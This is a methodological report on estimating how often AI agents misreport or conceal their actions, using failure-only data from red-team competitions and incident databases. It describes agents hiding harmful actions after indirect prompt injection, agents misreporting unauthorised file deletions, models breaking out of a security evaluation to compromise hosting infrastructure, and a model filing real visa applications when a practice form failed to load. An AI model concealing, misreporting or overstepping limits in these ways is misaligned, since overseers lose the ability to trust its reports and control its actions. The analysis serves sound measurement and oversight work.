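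Moon and Kim's data show that a case-only result can depend heavily on the assumption of independence. They studied whether blood chromium and blood sugar interact in raising the risk of albuminuria (protein in the urine), using 1,396 people from a US health survey. The analysis of everyone gave an interaction factor of 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.60. The case-only analysis gave a statistically significant 0.59, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.95. Moon and Kim treated chromium and blood sugar as independent because the odds ratio between them was 0.76 with an interval of 0.47 to 1.06, which includes 1. But if the odds ratio is in fact 0.76, the interaction factor is 0.59/0.76, or about 0.78, and the significant result may be due in large part to a false assumption.

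Independence is easier to believe when people don't control the exposure, and *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* gives air pollution as an example. Assigning write access at random does not give an AI company the same assurance, because the agent writes its report after using the access, which can change what it reports.

The independence assumption often fails outside genetics too. Rundle, Bader and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research*, analysed pedestrians killed on US roads in 2017 and 2018. Alcohol use among the dead varied with age, but surveys show that how often people drink also varies with age, so this pattern on its own doesn't show that drinking affects the risk of older and younger pedestrians differently. Rundle and colleagues also looked at earlier studies that compared drunk and sober pedestrians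 who had been injured or killed, and none mentioned the assumption.

#### Common failures

Rarity matters only for some versions of the no-interaction assumption. Moon and Kim point out that the equation above is exact for risk ratios, however common failures are. But analysts usually fit logistic models, in which "no interaction" means that misreporting multiplies the odds of failure by a constant. When failures are rare, odds and risks are nearly equal, so using odds instead of risks makes little difference.

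It matters more for an agent that fails often. Suppose the failure risk is 20% with neither feature, write access doubles the odds of failure, and misreporting multiplies them by ten. The risk is then 33% with write access alone, 71% with misreporting alone, and 83% with both. The interaction factor for risks is 0.70, so the failure-only odds ratio is 1.46 instead of 2.09.

This error is downward, whereas pooling failures with comparison runs pushed the odds ratio up. *Genetic effects on the commensal microbiota in inflammatory bowel disease patients*, the patients-only study, also derives a downward error. If a gene and a gut bacterium independently raise the risk of disease, they will tend to look negatively associated among patients. Under other causal arrangements, studying only patients weakens a real association, removes one that exists only because of the disease, or has no effect.

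### How wide are the limits on the overall rate?

If the analyst knows that π is 1.2%, the failures put firm limits on the overall misreporting rate. The 500 failures with misreporting make up 0.5% of all runs. The 98.8% of runs that did not fail might contain no misreporting at all, or every one of them might contain it. Therefore

0.012 × 0.417 + 0.988 × 0 ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ 0.012 × 0.417 + 0.988 × 1

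which is a range from 0.5% to 99.3%. Its width is always 1 − π, so collecting more failures of the same agent doesn't narrow it. If the analyst doesn't know π either, any rate between 0 and 100% is possible.

The limits on the odds ratio are even less useful. If the analyst also knows that half of all runs have write access, the odds ratio could still be anything from about 0.00004 to 54,000, depending on which non-failures involve misreporting.

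Economists call this kind of analysis partial identification. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) applies it to a different gap in the data, where language models label texts and nobody observes the true labels. Without further restrictions, the true share of texts with a given label could be anything from 0 to 100%. The paper proves that a valid 95% confidence set must then cover at least 95% of that range on average.

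Their argument also applies to failure-only samples. Every overall rate from 0.5% to 99.3% is compatible with the same flagged transcripts, so a valid 95% interval must include each of these rates at least 95% of the time. Its average length must therefore be at least 0.95 × 98.8, or about 94 percentage points. Standard software would give an interval of 38.9% to 44.5% for the 1,200 transcripts, but that interval is for the rate among failures.

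The range shrinks by more than half if we assume that runs with misreporting are at least as likely to fail as other runs. Misreporting then cannot be more common overall than it is among failures, so the upper limit falls to 41.7%. This assumption seems reasonable for misreporting and unauthorised actions. It would be a poor one for a behaviour such as asking the user for permission, which probably goes with fewer unauthorised actions. Its share among failures would therefore underestimate its share among all runs.

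In Chen and colleagues' problem, similar ordering assumptions do not narrow the range at all, because the labels could still be pure noise. Chen and colleagues need outside evidence on how accurate the labels are to narrow it.

### How does the answer depend on the risk ratio?

To get a single figure from the failures, the analyst has to choose a risk ratio. For all runs together, the formula is

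odds of misreporting overall = odds of misreporting among failures / risk ratio

The odds among failures are 500/700, or 0.714. The table applies different risk ratios to the same 1,200 transcripts. The last two columns show the failure risks each ratio implies if π is 1.2%.

| Assumed risk ratio | Overall misreporting rate | Failure risk with misreporting | Failure risk without misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
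| 1 | 41.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 1.9% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 4.0% | 0.80% |
| 11.2 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 0.74% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 35.5% | 0.71% |

The value in the correct row is 11.2, slightly more than the 10 at each level of access, because misreporting is more common in runs with write access, which fail more often anyway.

An analyst who applies 41.7% to all runs implicitly assumes the first row, in which misreporting is unrelated to failure. That is an odd assumption, because people tend to study these two behaviours together because they suspect a connection.

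The failure risks implied by a risk ratio offer a rough check on whether it is plausible. With a risk ratio of 50, more than a third of all runs with misreporting would contain an unauthorised action, which someone who knows the agent well might consider too high. The largest risk ratio compatible with a failure rate of 1.2% is about 142. At that value, every run with misreporting is a failure, and the overall rate of misreporting is at its lower limit of 0.5%.

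Sampling error is minor by comparison. With the risk ratio fixed at 11.2, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 5.4% to 6.7%. Giving this interval without mentioning where the 11.2 came from would badly understate the uncertainty.

Borrowing a risk ratio from another study doesn't reliably recover the overall rate. Ozer and colleagues' odds ratio between cheating and omitting the conflict was 11.8 before they corrected for missed disclosures and 4.7 afterwards. Using these as risk ratios here would give overall rates of about 6% and 13%. Both ratios come from other models doing other tasks, so it is a coincidence that one of the resulting rates is close to the true one.

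A range for the risk ratio is easier to defend than a single value. An analyst who argues that the ratio is between 5 and 20 can conclude that the overall rate is between 3.4% and 12.5%. The uncertainty is in the ratio, so the manager can then question the argument for its range.

### Can a model or a prior fill the gap?

Statisticians sometimes estimate quantities for a whole population from a selected part of it. The best-known example is James Heckman's work on women's wages, which *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* describes. Researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs, and women who could earn little may choose not to work. Econometricians typically correct for this by assuming a form for the missing information, such as a joint normal distribution for the unobserved influences on wages and on the decision to work. Without such an assumption, they cannot recover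 the effect in Heckman's model.

Heckman also had more data than the analyst does. He knew the education, household assets and number of children of the women without jobs, and lacked only their wages. The analyst with a failure-only sample has no data on the non-failures.

#### A model of the curve

A logistic model can seem to separate b0 from c when a feature is continuous. Suppose the analyst records prompt length and assumes that misreporting multiplies the odds of failure by ten at every length. When the failure risk without misreporting is 0.5%, the risk ratio is 9.6. When that risk is 50%, the ratio is only 1.8, because the risk with misreporting cannot exceed 100%, and when it is 90%, the ratio is 1.1.

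If failures are nearly certain for very long prompts, the failures at those lengths are a nearly complete record of the runs. The analyst can estimate the misreporting rate at those lengths directly from these failures and use the model to extend it to shorter prompts. The software would rely on a bend in the log odds of misreporting, as it does when the likelihood has to estimate an unknown π. The bend is again too slight to use if failures are rare at every prompt length.

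Even a clear bend may have another cause. In the model, the log odds of misreporting among all runs are exactly linear in prompt length, but an agent whose reports get worse only beyond a certain length would also produce a bend. With only the failures, the analyst cannot tell which explanation is right, so the estimate of b0 depends on which one the analyst has ruled out in advance.

*Methods for modeling gene-environment interplay using polygenic risk scores* describes a case-only method for polygenic risk scores, which add up many small genetic effects on a disease. The method assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Among unexposed people with the disease, the mean score is then μ + σ²β, where β is the effect of the score on risk. This sum has the same structure as b0 + c, and assuming normality does not separate its two terms. The method takes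 μ from an outside dataset, or from controls if the disease is rare. Even then, it cannot estimate the main effect of the environment on risk, because the sample has no controls.

#### A prior for the risk ratio

A Bayesian analysis can always produce an answer here. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The prior normally matters less as data accumulate, but its influence never goes away when the data cannot determine a quantity.

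*Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton, 2021) demonstrates this with data on 380 abattoir workers in New Zealand, 104 of whom had flu-like symptoms. The paper estimates how much the risk of symptoms would fall if nobody were exposed to leptospira bacteria. The original researchers had surveyed workers with and without symptoms together, but the paper treats the data as if they had recruited the two groups separately, so that the share of workers with symptoms was unknown.

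Pirikahu and colleagues then tried two priors. One assumed that symptoms were rare, at about 1 in 1,000 on average, and gave an estimated fall in risk of 0.13 percentage points. The other assumed that exposure was uncommon, and gave 2.5 points. The data actually came from a full survey, and analysing them that way gives about 4 points. The 95% interval under the first prior stopped at 0.5 points, so it looked precise but excluded the full survey's estimate. They write that for the unknown share of workers with symptoms, the prior "simply becomes the posterior".

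The same thing happens with the risk ratio. Suppose the analyst's prior for the ratio has a median of 5 and a 95% range of about 1.3 to 20, and is independent of the prior for the misreporting rate among failures. The overall misreporting rate then has a posterior median of 12.5% and a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 36%. The interval would be the same with 1.2 million failures instead of 1,200. A colleague whose prior has a median of 20 and the same relative width would get a posterior median of 3.4% and an interval of 0.9% to 12% from the same transcripts.

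If the prior were placed on the overall misreporting rate and the risk ratio, the analysis would look different because the data would change the distributions of both. The failures rule out combinations that don't produce a misreporting rate of 41.7% among failures, but they can't distinguish between the remaining combinations, such as an overall rate of 12.5% with a risk ratio of 5 and an overall rate of 1.4% with a risk ratio of 50. Pirikahu and colleagues describe these combinations as a ridge, which more data make narrower but don't shrink to a point.

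A prior is still a reasonable way to summarise beliefs about the risk ratio, and it is more informative than a single row of the sensitivity table. But the analyst has to present the result as a consequence of those beliefs and show how it changes under other priors.

### Claims that remain valid

The analyst can reliably estimate misreporting among failures if the collection holds all the failures or a random sample of them. The 41.7% rate, its confidence interval and the separate rates with and without write access can be calculated without π or a risk ratio. They would be wrong if the collector had favoured failures with misreporting, which is a particular worry for incident databases.

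They also depend on accurate labels. If a language model judges which reports are false, Chen and colleagues' bounds show how far its errors could matter. Suppose the judge flags 41.7% of the failures, and a separate check shows that it catches at least 90% of false reports and correctly clears at least 95% of accurate ones. The true share among failures then lies between

(0.417 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95 = 38.6% and 0.417 / 0.90 = 46.3%

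before allowing for sampling error. Unlike the limits on the overall rate, this range is narrow enough to be useful.

If the company also knows how many runs took place, the analyst can report how often the two behaviours occur together, which here is 500 in 100,000 runs, or 0.5%. For some purposes this rate matters more than the overall rate of misreporting, because an agent that does something unauthorised and then misreports it is especially hard to supervise.

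The odds ratio of 2.09 is meaningful even when there is an interaction. Rundle and colleagues explain this with a study by Begg and Zhang, who divided bladder cancers into those with and without a mutation. Among patients, the odds ratio between smoking and the mutation equals the odds ratio between smoking and cancer with the mutation, divided by the odds ratio between smoking and cancer without it. The same holds for risk ratios. In the running example, write access multiplies the risk of a failure with misreporting by 400/100 = 4, and the risk of one without misreporting by 460/240 = 1.92. Dividing 4 by 1.92 gives the odds ratio of 2.09.

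The failures provide only the quotient. As Rundle and colleagues note, a value of 2 could mean that the exposure doubles the risk of the first type and leaves the second unchanged, or that it leaves the first unchanged and halves the second. Among the pedestrians killed in their road data, those aged 60 or over were less likely than those aged 16 to 20 to have been killed by a drunk driver rather than a sober one. This does not show that older pedestrians are at lower risk of being killed.

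This is the right way to read the odds ratio for behaviours that can occur only in a failed run, such as disclosing unsafe acts, which Jha and colleagues measured.

Comparisons between agents need the same care. Suppose a second agent misreports in 30% of its failures, compared with 41.7% for the first. The second agent is then more likely to report an incident accurately. But if its risk ratio is 2, it misreports in 17.6% of all runs, nearly three times as often as the first agent.

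## Do red-team datasets meet the conditions?

Published red-team datasets usually fail the most basic condition because they contain only successful attacks. The complete logs behind them are more useful because they also include failed attacks, which can serve as comparison runs. However, these logs cover agents only under attack, not in ordinary use.

The other two conditions are that inclusion depends only on the primary failure or on recorded features, and that the analyst knows the failure rate. The organisers of two public competitions have published enough about their sampling to let readers check both conditions.

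### Two competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran both competitions on its website with support from government institutes and AI developers. Participants attacked anonymous AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a challenge held in March and April 2025, in which an attack succeeded if the agent violated its policy in any way, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which participants planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email. In this report's terms, each attempt is a run and a successful attack is a primary failure.

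| | 2025 agent challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Benchmark limit per model and scenario | 5 | 9 |

The 2025 paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, but this is a share of user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Using it as π for individual attempts would overstate the failure rate almost fourfold.

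Both benchmarks are sets of successful attacks that researchers can reuse to test other models. As records of the competitions, they are failure-only samples. The limits also make the sampling fraction differ between models. In the Arena, about 1,670 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, and the benchmark includes 344 of them, or about a fifth. About 60 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and the benchmark includes 44, or roughly three-quarters.

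If the organisers chose the nine attacks at random, the limit of nine does not bias estimates within a single model and scenario. To average over all successes, the analyst has to weight the attacks, which requires the number of successes for every combination of model and scenario. If a combination had 90 successes, for example, each of its nine attacks should count ten times. In the 2025 benchmark, the organisers first removed attacks that a stricter AI judge did not accept, so selection may also depend on anything in the transcript that influenced this judge.

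### When the definition of success includes the secondary behaviour

In the Arena, a successful attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it. A programmatic check, the tool judge, looked for the harmful action. An AI model, the prompt judge, scored the agent's visible response on one to three criteria. These always included concealment, and some scenarios also required a misleading explanation.

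Suppose an analyst takes D to be a successful attack and Y to be concealment. Apart from judging errors, Y is 1 in every failure because the organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent concealed its actions. A finding that agents concealed their actions in 100% of successful attacks would only restate the competition's rules. The analyst also could not compute an odds ratio between concealment and any other feature, since no failure has Y = 0.

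Seven scenarios appear to be exceptions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) says that an attack counts only if the agent both acts harmfully and hides it from the user. However, the paper counts any submission that passes "all applicable judges", and the organisers used both judges in 32 scenarios, only the prompt judge in two, and only the tool judge in seven. In those seven, a harmful action alone appears to have been enough. Concealment could then vary among the successful attacks, and someone could estimate how often it occurred by reading the transcripts. Pooling these scenarios with the others would push the estimate towards 100%.

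It would be better to define D as the harmful action alone, whatever the agent told the user. Dziemian and colleagues report figures close to this. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tool judge about 16% of the time, and the paper gives a rate of about 53% for passing both judges. Multiplying the two gives 8.5%, this model's overall success rate, so the 53% seems to be the share of harmful actions in which the response also met the criteria. For Claude Opus 4.5 the equivalent share was 23.7%. Depending on the model, between half and three-quarters of the harmful actions did not count as successes, because the response revealed something or missed another criterion.

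Counting a harmful action as a success only if the agent conceals it also affects the measured rates of secondary behaviours that the rules do not mention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions and conceals 400 of them. It makes a false statement about some other part of its work in 200 of the concealed cases and 60 of the rest. The rate of false statements is 26% among all harmful actions but 50% among the successes. The 2025 challenge avoids this problem because most policy violations counted whether or not the agent hid them.

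### How participants chose which runs to submit

Arena participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 25% of attempts (67,634). A participant who sees the agent warn the user about an attack has little reason to submit it, so the submissions probably include too few of the harmful actions that agents disclosed. If so, inclusion depends on Y even among failures, and none of the earlier corrections account for that.

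Suppose an agent conceals 40% of its harmful actions, and participants submit 90% of the concealed ones and 30% of the disclosed ones. The concealment rate among submissions is then 36 / (36 + 18) = 67%, so the odds of concealment have tripled. If participants submit at these rates at every level of X, the odds ratio between X and concealment is still correct, for the same reason that sampling by D preserves the odds ratio between X and D. The odds ratio would be wrong if, for example, participants missed disclosure more easily in coding transcripts than in emails.

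We don't know how strong this selection was. The judges rejected 87% of submissions, so participants either predicted the judges' decisions badly or submitted many attempts without much thought.

The other 203,954 attempts received no automated judgment, and the published success rates count them as unsuccessful. Some may have been successes that nobody submitted, in which case the true failure rate is above 3.2%. This matters for estimates of failure risk but much less for the average of Y over all attempts, because failures would still be a small part of the total.

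In the 2025 challenge, participants got instant feedback from automated judges and could ask human experts to review a rejected attack. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, these experts came from the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. Appeals can correct cases where the judges missed a model's failure, but participants have no reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accept an attack.

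Runs wrongly accepted as successful attacks can greatly distort estimates when real failures are rare. In the invented population, if a judge flags every run with an unauthorised action but also 1% of the other runs, 45% of the flagged runs are not failures. The measured misreporting rate falls from 41.7% to 25.4%, as it did when the analyst deliberately added 1% of the non-failures.

### What searching for prompts does

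Red teamers do not choose prompts at random. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. Twenty of them thought of red teaming as a search for prompts that work. Most interviewees were PhD students, so practice inside companies may differ.

Searching changes how common each value of X is in the dataset. Suppose that a run's chance of inclusion depends on X and D but not on Y once these are fixed. All failures with the same X then have the same chance of inclusion, whether or not they involve misreporting, and so

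P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 1, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 1)

The search therefore doesn't change the rate of Y among failures at each level of X. It also doesn't change the odds ratio between X and Y among failures, which depends only on these rates. It does change averages over different values of X.

Suppose a red team finds that write access makes unauthorised actions easier to produce, so it gives the agent write access in 90% of runs instead of 50% and changes nothing else about the agent.

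| Quantity | Deployment | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting among failures with write access | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Misreporting among failures without write access | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Misreporting among all failures | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| Misreporting among all runs | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Failure rate | 1.2% | 1.6% |

An analyst who knows that half of deployed runs have write access can undo these changes by reweighting. This is easy here because X has only two values and the red team used both.

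#### Features that nobody recorded

Real prompts differ in far more ways than their level of access. If X records only the task type, the red team may still have chosen wordings that affect Y within each type. Suppose that, within one task type, one style of prompt accounts for 5% of an agent's failures in deployment and 80% of those in a red-team dataset, and that the agent misreports in 60% of failures with this style and 20% of the others. The misreporting rate among failures on that task type is then 22% in deployment and 52% in the dataset.

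This is a particular worry for the Arena because participants needed the agent to conceal its action, so they were searching for prompts that affected the secondary behaviour as well as the primary failure. A concealment rate from these runs would partly measure participants' skill at finding such prompts, even if the organisers had judged every attempt and kept every harmful action.

Some kinds of run may also be missing from the data altogether. Every Arena attempt involves hostile material, but most runs in an ordinary month of deployment presumably do not. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the data contain no runs without hostile material.

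#### Prompts chosen after seeing earlier results

Participants usually revise a prompt after it fails, so the next value of X depends on earlier outcomes. This causes no bias on its own if the log keeps every attempt, the analysis accounts for the prompt, and the agent starts each attempt afresh. Bias arises when people discard attempts because of what happened in them.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe two procedures that produce failure-only samples. One interviewee kept only prompts whose responses a safety classifier had labelled harmful. Another used a classifier to pick out offensive outputs and treated those as the positive test cases.

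Keeping prompts that worked once also exaggerates how reliably they work. If a team tries 1,000 prompts that each have a 2% chance of causing a failure, about 20 will cause one. Each retained prompt then has a record of one failure in one attempt, although it is no more likely to cause a failure than the discarded prompts. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks in their benchmark did not work again on the model they had originally broken.

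The search can also make two models hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and the organisers say this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Participants had presumably learned by then which prompts worked, so o3 faced tougher prompts than models included from the start.

### Repeated attempts and uneven effort

Prizes influence how long participants keep trying. In the 2025 challenge, $86,000 of the $171,800 prize fund went to leaderboards where a participant could score only once for each model and behaviour. Participants chasing these prizes had good reason to move on to another model or behaviour after a success.

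When participants stop attacking an agent after their first success, each agent's share of the failures changes. Suppose one agent fails in half of its runs and misreports in 80% of those failures, while another fails in 1% of its runs and misreports in 20% of those failures. With 10,000 attempts on each agent, 79% of all failures would involve misreporting, because nearly all the failures come from the first agent. If every participant instead attacks each agent until the first success, both agents contribute the same number of failures and the figure falls to 50%. Each agent's own misreporting rate is the same in both cases.

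Participants' effort was also very uneven. The 50 most active Arena participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts, the submissions and the successes. Attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they give less information than the same number of independent attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but not near copies. Their analysis of successful attacks included a group of 63 almost identical ones from a single participant, spread over 21 scenarios and nine models.

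Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an estimate. When each person contributes m runs and any two runs by the same person have a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The top 50 participants had around 7,600 successes between them, or 152 each on average. If the correlation in Y were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 8.6, and these successes would be as informative as about 890 independent ones. Confidence intervals should then be almost three times as wide as those from standard software. Unequal contributions within the top 50 would widen them further.

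The published intervals look too narrow for this reason. For agents that use text-based tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, the width expected from about 90,000 independent attempts. An analyst with participant identifiers can get more accurate intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole participants instead of single attempts. The bootstrap corrects the stated precision, but the estimate will still reflect the prompts that a few dozen people liked to use.

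### Choosing a target distribution first

An average is meaningful only if the analyst says which runs it covers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument about attack success rates, the share of attacks that judges count as successful, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat each published rate as an estimate of a probability in some population, and say researchers should define that population before collecting data. The definition must specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows.

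The 2025 challenge shows how much the distribution of attacks can matter. The success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks, where the participant talks to the agent, and 27.1% for indirect attacks, where the hostile text is in other material. The overall rate of 12.7% depends on how often participants chose each type. If the rate for each type stayed the same, the overall rate would be 16.4% if half of the sessions were indirect and 6.8% if one in twenty were. Which overall rate is correct depends on the population being estimated.

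The same applies to a secondary behaviour. The overall rate of Y is the rate at each x, averaged over how common each x is in the target population:

P(Y = 1) = sum over x of P(Y = 1 | X = x) × P(X = x)

A red-team log can help with the first factor. The second has to come from data on the population the analyst wants to describe, such as a company's usage logs.

Chouldechova and colleagues also show that the number of tries can change what a rate measures. They criticise a comparison between two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%, because the first rate is based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

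Counting a secondary behaviour per prompt would have a similar effect. If an agent misreports in 6% of runs and a red team runs each prompt 50 times, the agent will misreport at least once for about 95% of prompts, assuming all prompts are equally likely to produce misreporting. The rate therefore has to be calculated per run or per prompt to match the claim it supports.

The requests may not belong to the intended population. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Of the ten in the political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A rate of misreporting "among harmful responses" would be hard to interpret if many of the responses were harmless.

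Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. In one of their examples, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. But the observed success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the attack method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method can change an observed harm rate even though the model stays the same. Researchers can't always correct for this later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because reanalysing existing logs was not enough.

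Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, recommends writing a test specification in advance that lists the kinds of attack to cover, the minimum number of prompts for each, how difficult they should be, and how to score responses. The specification would make clear which values of X a dataset covers. To average over those values, an analyst would still need to add how common each kind of attack is in the target population.

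### Failed attacks as comparison runs

Red teaming can produce comparison runs, but the published files omit them. The Arena log contains 262,940 attempts that did not count as successes. These involve the same participants, scenarios and models as the successes, so they are much better comparison runs than ordinary customer sessions. Anyone with the full log could estimate secondary behaviours for the whole population of Arena attempts.

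Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 of the 8,648 recorded successes and 1,000 of the other attempts at random, and looks for any false statement in the agent's final response. Each sampled success represents about 8.6 attempts, and each of the others represents about 263. If half of the sampled successes and a tenth of the others contain a false statement, the raw rate is 30%, but the weighted estimate is

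(8,648 × 0.5 + 262,940 × 0.1) / 271,588 = 11.3%

The unjudged attempts do not bias this figure. The analyst sampled by whether the log records a success and knows exactly how many attempts are in each group, so the weights are right even if some attempts with no recorded success did succeed. To study how false statements relate to harmful actions, though, someone would have to check the unjudged attempts for harmful actions. The tool judge is automatic, so this should take little work wherever the log includes the agent's tool calls.

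The secondary behaviour must also be possible in a failed attack, which rules out concealment of a harmful action. But an agent can fail to tell the user that it has found a hostile instruction whether or not it obeys, so the rate of this behaviour is defined for all Arena attempts. The behaviour also matters because users would probably want to know that someone had tampered with their email.

Few people can currently do this analysis. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received the full Arena data, and AI developers received data on attacks against their own models and open-weight models. The public can download the testing software and 95 attacks, all of them successful.

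Even with the full log, the estimates describe an unusual population. Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as the frequency of real-world attacks. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models and asked some providers to turn off their safety filters, which a company might not do in deployment.

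This population is reasonable for the competition's purpose. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that such events help measure how well models withstand attackers who adapt to their defences. A company that wants to know how often its agent stays silent about hostile instructions under determined attack could learn a lot from the log. The log would be much less useful to the manager who asked how often an agent misreports its actions in general, because even the failed attacks are runs in which somebody was trying to manipulate the agent.

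## Do incident databases meet the conditions?

Incident databases break the condition that inclusion depends on the primary failure alone. A failure reaches a public database only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and an agent that misreports its actions can make both less likely. Incident databases do include failures from ordinary use, so in that respect they seem better suited to the manager's question than red-team logs.

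### How a failure becomes a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The last column of the table applies these stages to the invented agent.

| Stage | What has to happen | How misreporting could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | The closing report leaves out the deleted files |
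| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | The user blames a colleague |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The user keeps only the agent's false account |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company would rather not admit that its agent lied |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | A lying agent makes a better news story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | A database of deceptive AI leaves out honest failures |

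A failure's chance of inclusion is the product of its chances of passing each stage, so a difference at any one stage affects the final chance. Suppose people detect 80% of the failures the agent reports honestly and 16% of those it misreports, and one in eight detected failures of either kind passes the other five stages. The database then receives 10% of the honestly reported failures and 2% of the misreported ones.

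According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to an identifiable English-speaking victim, and least likely to include slow or diffuse harm. If agents misreport severe failures more often than trivial ones, a database that favours severe failures will also overrepresent misreporting. An analyst could adjust for this if the database recorded severity and included some failures at every level of severity, but it may contain no trivial ones.

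*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures and found that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of them (53%). People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The sample is small, leans towards severe cases and includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI. Every case also became public eventually, so the share of all failures that trigger no alert could be much higher.

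Developers find some failures only when they look for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers then quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

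Disclosure often depends on the developer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the public learned of them in October, when Anthropic disclosed them.

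At the capture stage, one event can produce several entries. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Percentages of raw entries therefore partly measure how long the press covered each event.

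### When concealment affects inclusion

The next table applies the 10% and 2% reporting rates to the agent's 1,200 failures.

| Write access (X) | Failures without misreporting | Failures with misreporting | Reports without misreporting | Reports with misreporting | Share of reports with misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 100 | 24 | 2 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 460 | 400 | 46 | 8 | 14.8% |
| All | 700 | 500 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |

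The agent misreports in 41.7% of its failures but in only 12.5% of the reports. In general,

odds of misreporting among reports = odds among failures × (reporting rate for concealed failures / reporting rate for open failures)

which here is 0.714 × 0.2 = 0.143. An analyst with only the database loses the one figure that a failure-only sample was supposed to supply reliably.

The 12.5% is closer than the 41.7% to the true rate among all runs, 6%, but only because two errors partly cancel. Collecting only failures raises the estimated misreporting rate, and missing concealed failures lowers it. Misreporting runs are 11.2 times as likely as others to fail, so the errors would cancel exactly if open failures were 11.2 times as likely as concealed ones to enter the database. Nobody could tell from the reports whether that condition held.

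The bias can also go the other way. If the press finds dishonest agents more interesting, so that 10% of concealed failures and 2% of open ones enter the database, 78% of the reports will involve misreporting.

The odds ratio between write access and misreporting is still 2.09 among the reports, because concealment reduces the chance of inclusion by the same factor at both levels of access. These factors could easily differ. For example, if changes to files left visible damage, so that people reported 6% of the concealed failures with write access instead of 2%, the odds ratio among the reports would rise to 6.26.

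#### Why a likelihood built on D cannot detect the problem

A different agent could produce the same 80 reports. If it misreported in 150 of its 1,200 failures, 30 without write access and 120 with it, and every failure had a 1-in-15 chance of inclusion, the expected counts would match the table exactly. A likelihood that assumes inclusion depends on D alone therefore fits the reports perfectly and gives an estimate of 12.5% for the share of failures that involve misreporting. No test of fit can reject that assumption, and collecting more reports would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

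Comparison runs don't solve this either. Suppose the analyst adds a random sample of non-failures with sampling fraction f0, and fits the earlier model in which the log odds of failure are γ0 + γ1x + γ2y. Among the sampled runs,

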